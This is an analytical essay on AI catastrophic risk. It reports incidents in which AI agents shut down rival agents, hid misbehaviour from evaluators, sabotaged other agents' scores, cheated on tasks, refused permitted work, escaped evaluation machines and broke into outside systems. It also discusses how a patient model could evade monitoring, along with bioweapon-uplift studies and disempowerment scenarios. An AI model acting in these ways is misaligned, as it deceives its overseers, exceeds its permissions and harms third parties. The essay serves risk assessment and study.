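Some of the behaviour Anthropic has reported looks more like competition for resources. In one experiment where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent, according to a Japanese trade press report, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The model also tried to hide its misbehaviour from evaluation and make other agents score worse. On other occasions it refused permitted tasks because it judged them harmful. So not all of its faults were attempts to get more for itself, which gives some support to Thorstad's jumble.

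### The incidents of 2026

Agents have also broken rules outside experiments. In the most serious known case, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the attacks on other companies to July, and describes groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. Yudkowsky and Soares have long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, so they were likely to interpret the events pessimistically, but OpenAI itself has acknowledged the Hugging Face incident.

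Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human preferences and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says two of the main steps were missing: the agents did not come to treat humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely. He believes current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

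*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, takes the opposite view and sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Its two writers have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of catastrophe, and they say openly that they have no special knowledge of AI, though their argument should be judged on its merits. It seems to me to address the wrong question. Dung's premise requires a system that keeps choosing effective means to an end, whether or not it has a will of its own in some deeper sense. The writers accept that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating.

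Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests from the same outside supplier. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's searches for such cases. The first, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases and missed the fourth, which dated from January and was discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

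A model that attacks what it believes to be a practice target is doing what it was asked to do, so these cases are weaker evidence about aims than OpenAI's cases are. Anthropic went further, telling Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that statement, according to a list of criticisms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

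### Why Anthropic raised its rating

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave practically the same rating in February 2026, then raised it from "very low" to "low" in August.

The new rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies to the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily for their own work. The report considers eight ways such models could do lasting damage. For example, they might deliberately do poor safety research, plant hidden code to help a later model, escape onto outside computers, or interfere with a government's decisions. Each of the eight could make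 a catastrophe more likely, though none would be a catastrophe in itself.

Anthropic estimates the risk from known misalignment separately from the risk from misalignment it may have missed. It asks how likely each kind is, how much harm it could do, and whether safeguards would stop it. Anthropic acknowledges some misalignment but expects little harm from it. The company thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did, the company would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

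Much of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If they are bad at hiding, finding no hidden goals is good evidence that there are none. The argument about safeguards relies on the same assumption. Anthropic expects a misbehaving model to make repeated attempts, so that monitoring will catch at least one. If monitoring had an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time. But a model that waited for one good opportunity would have only a 30% chance of being caught, and Dung expects a capable misaligned AI to wait.

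Anthropic later said it had changed the rating because the disclosures about its models' behaviour in hacking tests had left it more uncertain. It had not discovered a model with a secret plan. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. When the report came out, the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a further incident, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

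### What METR concluded

In October, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

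This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Since the criticism is severe and was still published, the veto is probably not a good reason to discount it.

Limited ability is an uncomfortable basis for reassurance, because ability is what companies are working hardest to improve. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private information and examined the danger from AI speeding up its own development. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

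METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, with "motive" meaning whether agents might attempt harmful actions at all. It found that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, and this finding covered motive as well as ability. So even before the summer's incidents, METR did not rely on the agents having good intentions. Its staff admit that they sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. If anything, these omissions would make the report too favorable to the companies.

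### What does good behaviour prove?

Current models usually do what people ask, and even the agents in the worst known incident showed no sign of aiming to rule anyone. An optimist can reasonably take this as evidence that the models' aims are fairly safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely it is that a dangerous aim would have shown by now.

Suppose someone starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden aim of gaining control, and that a safe model never triggers a false alarm. If such an aim would have come to light 90% of the time, a clean record reduces the suspicion to about 1%. If it would have come to light 20% of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 8%. Optimists and pessimists can therefore look at the same record and disagree mainly about the chance of detection.

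The chance of detecting misbehaviour in today's models is probably fairly high. Unlike a patient and skilful deceiver, they cheat often and get caught often. Still, nobody knows how many cases have gone unnoticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own cases, and its largest search relied on Claude to judge other Claude models.

More capable successors will probably be harder to catch. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Cotra, who works at METR but writes here for herself, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control, and that models may have learned to do well on the tests companies publish. A weak model's restraint is also poor evidence that a strong one would hold back, because the weak model had nothing to gain from an attempt that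 was bound to fail.

Pessimists go too far if they count bad behaviour as evidence of dangerous aims and good behaviour as evidence of deception, because then no observation could reassure them. Future models will also have much in common with current ones if companies keep training them in similar ways. Current models' behaviour would be much weaker evidence about systems built under a different paradigm, and Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects such a paradigm, thinks those systems would behave worse.

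On balance, the evidence does not suggest that today's systems have a lasting desire to control humanity, but it does suggest that training can produce systems that exceed the limits people set in pursuit of a score, and that acquire resources and access along the way. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. A more capable system of this kind could come to seek control over the people who set its score or could switch it off, even if it did not want power from the start.

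## Could AI, or people using it, physically kill everyone?

To kill everyone, an AI or a person using one would need a physical means of reaching more than eight billion people, some of them on remote islands or at polar research stations. This is much harder than killing a great many people. Warnings about AI and weapons often fail to distinguish three claims: that AI makes a deadly attack more likely, that it makes a global catastrophe more likely, and that it could cause extinction. There is some direct evidence about attacks, less about global catastrophe, and very little besides argument about extinction. The most detailed argument about extinction comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

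### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 three researchers at RAND tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One of them, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and counted only complete extinction. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would support it only as far as they had searched. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate overheating of the planet.

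The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it somehow launched all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries hold. The explosions could not hit everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Vermeer expects such a war would be cataclysmic, but that some people would probably survive.

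Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Each extra 9 after the decimal point divides the survivors by ten, so at 99.9999% about 8,300 of today's 8.3 billion people would remain. This assumes the disease reaches everybody. If 1% of people never caught it, 83 million would survive even if it killed everyone it infected, so an attacker's main difficulty is infecting everyone. RAND's team thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to get to them some other way. According to extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could not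 determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario and could not rule it out.

Even if AI made ordinary climate change worse, people could still live somewhere, if only near the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but acknowledged it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. Production on that scale would take factories, raw materials and a large workforce, and the AI would have to hide its purpose from international monitors until it was too late.

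RAND's hypothesis held for nuclear weapons, remained unresolved for pathogens, and may have failed for greenhouse gases, so it fared worse than the sceptical tone of Vermeer's article suggests.

Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need, and says its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
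- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

RAND's claim that nobody could carry out these scenarios by accident seems right in a world that people still control. It is open to question after an AI takeover. An AI that ran the world's industry for some other purpose could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, much as people have wiped out many species without meaning to, often just by taking their land.

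The last requirement is the furthest from being met. If a pandemic killed most people, the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, and the AI would stop before it had killed the survivors. To avoid this, it would need robots able to run and repair a whole industrial economy. RAND applies the requirement to all three scenarios, but it fits the greenhouse gas scenario badly, because gases that persist for centuries would keep heating the planet after the AI that released them had stopped running.

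### What RAND's critics say

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that specialises in these risks, responded with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected, among other things, that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known threats. RAND's researchers had to predict the choices of something much cleverer than they are in order to say what a superintelligence could not do. Other groups list more threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes nanotechnology and space-based weapons among the new weapons of mass destruction that AI systems might make.

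RAND studied three weapons, and its result doesn't rule out others. In 1900, a careful survey of known explosives would have missed the atomic bomb. RAND could reply that its hypothesis was about scenarios that somebody can describe. A reader who commented on the Observatory's article similarly argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so a critic ought to offer at least one strategy that would work. An unknown weapon would also have to reach the same dispersed people, and someone or something would have to build it in quantity. These are fair points about the burden of proof, but RAND's result is still only good evidence about an AI that uses existing means. It is much weaker evidence about one that has had ten years to do its own research.

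The Observatory's better objection is that an AI would not need to kill everyone at once. Conquerors usually show enough force to make resistance look pointless. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the Germans bombed Rotterdam and killed 1,150 people by the Observatory's count, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control this way could then kill people by any method, over any length of time, and could even order some of them to make the weapons.

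The Rotterdam figure understates what it took to conquer the Netherlands. It leaves out the soldiers who died in the days before the bombing, and the Dutch were surrendering to an army that was already in their country. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. An AI would have to subdue every country that could resist, leaving none free to help the others.

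Still, the order of events matters a great deal, because an AI that had already taken over would meet two of RAND's four requirements, control of physical systems and human help. It would hardly need secrecy, and it could keep people alive until it had built machines to replace them. RAND might answer that it chose a narrow subject on purpose, as the same commenter argued, and that loss of control doesn't make nuclear weapons more lethal. That defends the study well but isn't reassuring, since a permanent loss of control is itself an existential catastrophe. The hard part of the Observatory's scenario is winning and keeping control against opposition, which today's systems probably can't do.

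Vermeer opposes shutting AI development down because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Observatory thinks that waiting to see what happens would be irresponsible. RAND's physical findings can't settle this policy disagreement, since someone could accept all of them and still think that even a small chance of extinction is unacceptable.

### Can AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

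A deadly attack using AI doesn't require a misaligned system, because the person using it supplies the motive. The usual worry is that someone who wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the training could learn how from an AI.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The companies' biological filters were off. Everyone attempted five tasks that together represent the stages of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The laboratory was fully equipped,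 and participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. A gap of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse, and the groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. But the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a small harmful effect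 remained possible and a threefold benefit was unlikely.

The models often gave wrong answers on the design work, which held the AI users back because novices were poorly placed to notice the errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because manual work is easier to learn by watching. By the last week, the AI users found the models less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

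Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial was too small, with only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. It therefore rules out a dramatic benefit to novices from those models, but not a smaller one that would still be worrying.

Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. The participants had the equipment and materials on hand, did the stages separately, and never had to hide anything. Other features made it harder, since a real attacker could study at home, work for longer than eight weeks and bring in friends, and might also be an expert. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

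The trial's largest limitation is its date. All the models were from mid-2025 or earlier, apart from GPT-5 and a Claude update that arrived during the trial, and their successors know more. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, reports that OpenAI's latest model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology on which experts average about 22%. The models in the trial had also beaten experts on tests of this kind, yet their users still struggled at the bench, so the score is less alarming than it looks. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. Progress on design is more relevant, because the 2025 models were weakest there. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with laboratory evidence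 that some of the resulting proteins work. A repeat of the trial might well give a different answer.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the radio station WDBO, it describes unnamed actors who tried to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* makes the stronger claim that researchers were using the models to develop such weapons. WDBO's wording is the safer guide, because research that could lead to a weapon is still far from producing one. Even so, the cases show that some people with dangerous projects turn to AI, which the trial could not show.

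### From an attack to a global catastrophe

An attack that killed thousands of people would be terrible but far short of a global catastrophe. A global biological catastrophe would probably require a pathogen that spreads on its own and is worse than known diseases. AI companies similarly distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones.

Anthropic has one threshold for risk from existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). It treats its best models as having reached CB-1. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. It had said that this judgement was much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

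That last admission matters because version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's models may well have met the old threshold, because by August the company was saying that they might significantly help such actors, though it said they did not meet the new one.

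There is a reasonable case for the change, since even a search engine helps a weapons programme, and such weapons are probably rare in large part because few people can invent a new one. But Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording leaves out every other way a model could help. An AI that made ten experts twice as fast could help them build a weapon sooner without replacing any of them.

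The tests behind the November assessment suggest that Mythos 5.2 is a very useful assistant with poor judgement. Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on two scenarios with the model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below CB-2 but doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden improvement in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the previous model and criticised that evidence for depending on labour-intensive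 tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

OpenAI divides the danger differently, rating a model High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to the 2025 *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to that model as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met the threshold. In November 2026 the company determined that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold. Mowshowitz, who quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that they deserve the next rating, Critical, but is not confident.

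These ratings measure help with parts of a project that would still need materials, skilled hands, secrecy and a group that wants the result, so they are not probabilities of global catastrophe. Most people who want to kill have a particular enemy in mind, and a disease that spreads by itself would also reach their own families. The evidence supports the claim that AI raises the risk of a biological catastrophe by making some of the expert work faster, but it gives no basis for estimating how much the risk increases.

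Nuclear war could kill as many people, and RAND's study is more worrying on this point than its result on extinction implies. The Observatory notes that the researchers saw a serious risk that AI-made disinformation might deceive the people with authority to launch nuclear weapons, or that AI might gain unauthorised control over nuclear systems. They set these risks aside only because they expected some people to survive the war.

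### How much do the defences change?

The companies' main defence is to stop the model from answering. In 2024, Anthropic planned to restrict access, filter questions and answers in real time, scan conversations afterwards, and respond quickly when somebody gets round the filters. By November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos, blocked most biology research requests and passed them to an older model. Organisations that need more can apply for vetted access to Mythos.

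Such filters also obstruct legitimate scientists, and Anthropic has been loosening them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the version before it. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible if nearly all the blocked requests were harmless.

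From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters were off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The company acknowledged that before April, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of the firms supplying the contractors. It later had another Claude model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 flagged conversations that could not be attributed to its own teams or official safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. More importantly, Anthropic acknowledged that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it didn't know about.

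SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why multiple layers of safeguards help. With the outer filters disabled, an early version refused only 2% of one set of dangerous requests, where previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards blocked the requests throughout, so the public would have had some protection even without the correction.

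These defences make an attack by an ordinary customer less likely. They offer less protection against a government with its own models, and little against a misaligned AI inside a company, where the filters may be off. The setting that disabled them for contractors was meant for internal use. Physical defences work whoever the attacker is. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and tighter limits on the strongest greenhouse gases. Early warning of a pandemic is especially valuable because it gives communities time to isolate themselves, and RAND's team saw isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction.

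### Would the survivors recover?

The number of survivors can be a misleading guide to whether humanity would survive. If a disease spared one person in 10,000 at random, a city of a million would have about 100 people left and most villages would have none. Those people would be grieving, surrounded by the dead, and mostly unable to farm or repair a water pump. RAND's team wrote that even a viable population could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster. They also thought that a determined attacker might combine methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody.

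Survivors in isolated communities would be much better off. On an island that closed its harbour in time, families would still have each other, their boats and their knowledge of how to live there. A thousand such people might do more for the survival of the species than many thousands scattered across dead cities. To cause extinction, an attacker would have to find nearly all of these communities, and could not rely on the disease because it would not have reached them.

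AI could make attacks more common without raising the risk of extinction proportionally. If AI mainly helps novices, the additional attackers will be those least able to reach people everywhere, including on remote islands. Human attackers would also have to keep killing after the society that fed and supplied them had collapsed. Extinction through human misuse of AI before 2040 therefore looks very unlikely, though the risk from an expert group with a much stronger AI than today's would be harder to dismiss.

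The greatest obstacle to an AI killing everyone on its own before 2040 is that it would have to keep running without people. A fast method such as a pandemic would kill the workers who keep the AI running, unless robots had already replaced them. Heating the planet with greenhouse gases would avoid that problem, but it would require a large industry to produce the gases and then time for the planet to heat. An AI that took control first could wait indefinitely. Extinction might then come well after 2040, even though humanity had lost the power to prevent it before then.

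## Could humanity lose control gradually, without any attack?

People could also lose control of their future without being attacked. AI might do so much scattered damage that civilisation eventually collapses. Or institutions might keep working, perhaps better than ever, while people lose their influence over them. This second possibility is harder to dismiss, even though a collapse is easier to picture.

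### Many small harms, then a shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing power, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

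Her reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part can spread to others, grow as they react to it, and may push the whole system past a threshold. One failed power station can bring down a grid. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and fakes are so common that nobody knows which messages are real. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but a blackout is much more dangerous if people don't believe the emergency broadcast telling them where to find water.

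In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) splits a closely related argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and together they will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. He leaves out the benefits of AI, such as better defences against hackers, because he only wants to show that the scenario deserves study. That aim is reasonable, but the omission means his argument can't show how likely the catastrophe is.

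The claim that such a collapse would be unrecoverable is hard to support, because one that took down the power grids would also stop the AI systems. The survivors would be poor but still in charge, and free to rebuild. Accumulated harm therefore seems more likely to cause a global catastrophe, or to leave society too weak to resist a takeover, than to end human control by itself.

### Why institutions serve people

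*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could lose control without a collapse. It starts by observing that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also influence them simply by being needed. A café sells a customer coffee because she has money, and she usually has money because an employer needs her work. Payments for labour have stayed near 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so the economy still consists mostly of people making things for other people.

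AI that did the work better and more cheaply would weaken both kinds of influence. A strike puts little pressure on a company that doesn't need the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend. Managers might go along with this even if they disliked it, because a firm that had a person check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Young people who expected AI to take over an occupation would stop training for it, leaving fewer people able to do the work and making AI more necessary. Companies that grew rich this way could use lobbying and advertising to weaken the laws and customs that might otherwise restrain them.

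Something similar could happen to culture. An ideology has always needed living followers, so one that destroyed its own community tended to disappear along with it. If AI systems could keep an ideology going by themselves, that limit would no longer apply.

People could gradually lose influence over society as a whole even if every AI system were aligned and did exactly what its owner asked, because each owner would be responding to competition from the others. Solving the technical problem of alignment would therefore not be enough to prevent this loss of control.

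Owning the AI might not be enough for people to keep collecting the profits. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, fears that people could become figureheads of a machine economy they don't understand. In an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he compared them to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. He admits that this is one of the vaguer parts of his case, and that people might go on collecting a small share forever.

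The comparison shows that owners can lose influence without anyone robbing them. It is a less useful guide to what happens next, because the aristocrats' power passed to other humans, who still needed food, houses and functioning courts.

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to get necessities, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

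### A government that doesn't need its workers

Suppose a government raises 120 billion a year, 90 billion of it from taxes on workers' wages and spending. If half the workforce strikes for a month, the government loses up to 3.75 billion, about 3% of its yearly revenue, and the hospitals and railways stop, so ministers will want to negotiate.

Now suppose that AI companies have taken over most production. The government raises 600 billion, only 30 billion of it from workers. The same strike costs 1.25 billion, or 0.2% of revenue, and the trains keep running. (The figures are invented.) The government can easily afford to pay every citizen a generous income, and at first it probably would. But the government now hardly depends on the citizens who rely on it for money.

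*Gradual Disempowerment* describes redistribution as shifting the burden. It would solve the economic problem by making everyone rely on the state's goodwill, just as the state's reasons for goodwill were weakening. The need for tax revenue is only one of those reasons. A government also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can delay carrying out its policies. AI could replace many of them too.

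The nearest real cases are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. They can pay the army and the elite to stay loyal, and they have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Duvenaud expects competition between countries to add to the pressure. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, a government that tolerated the disruption might fall behind one that didn't.

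There are good reasons to doubt that people would automatically lose their rights. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy, presumably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. Governments don't need pensioners' labour, yet politicians court them because they vote. People evidently keep their political power after losing economic importance, as long as elections still decide who governs.

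But Norway still needs its teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors, and pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old, so neither case shows what happens when a state needs almost nobody. The examples suggest that well-established democracies would hold out for longer, which matters a good deal when the question is what happens by 2040, but they can't show that they would do so indefinitely.

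### Would people simply let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks both Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, driven by feedback loops that only make things worse. In reality, people form movements, change laws and fight back, so a trend can branch or reverse. Expecting powerful AI might itself cause great upheaval before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

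This correction is useful but a little unfair. Kasirzadeh does include resistance. In one of her loops, citizens object to surveillance and the government responds with more of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* also considers why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and argues that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Duvenaud expects politicians to win by promising that AI will never take their voters' jobs, then find they have no workable way to keep the promise.

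Backlash could also make matters worse. A government frightened by unrest might automate its police sooner, and one frightened by a rival might automate its army. Even so, Jedlička's point makes a smooth, unnoticed loss of power much less likely. The timing of the backlash would matter as much as its strength, because people have far more bargaining power while employers and armies still need them.

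### How quickly is AI spreading?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known argument that there will be plenty of time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They distinguish between invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods), and adoption and diffusion (people taking up the products and reorganising their work around them). Because each stage has its own speed limits, they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

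Narayanan made the same case to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026). Mounk recalled a man, now famous in Silicon Valley, who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

The economic evidence of 2026 mostly fits their view. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, discussed the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of that evidence, which said that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In July, Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind's founder, said in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that AI was already very useful for writing code and was starting to be used in law and call centres, but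 that companies were not yet ready to rebuild themselves around it. In November, a speaker at a conference of American historians called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring, according to How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*.

Usage figures are a poor measure of disempowerment. AI use has spread quickly, to hundreds of millions of people every week, but someone who has a chatbot draft her emails still has her job, her salary and her power to strike. Employment figures can understate disempowerment, because an official who approves whatever the AI recommends still has a job. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes better measures, including the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision.

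Labour's share of output has been nearly stable for more than a century. To fall from 60% to 6% by the end of 2039, it would have to shrink by about 16% a year. If total pay stayed the same and AI produced all the extra output, that would require the economy to grow by about 19% a year. The AI 2040 scenario has even faster growth, averaging 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. *Faster, Please!* finds these economics absurd, although its writer takes superintelligence seriously. People could lose influence before labour's share fell that far, but the calculation gives some idea of how different the 2030s would have to be from today.

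### Could AI agents remove the bottlenecks?

Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them. An AI agent can operate the software a company already has and write any software that's missing. AI workers don't need years of training, because a company can copy one that already knows the job. An established firm that spends ten years reorganising itself around AI might lose its customers to a new firm that used agents from the start.

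Kapoor and Narayanan accept some premises of this reply. They wrote in May that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their argument about slow diffusion doesn't apply to misuse. In another post that month, they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the agents' logs. The five still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

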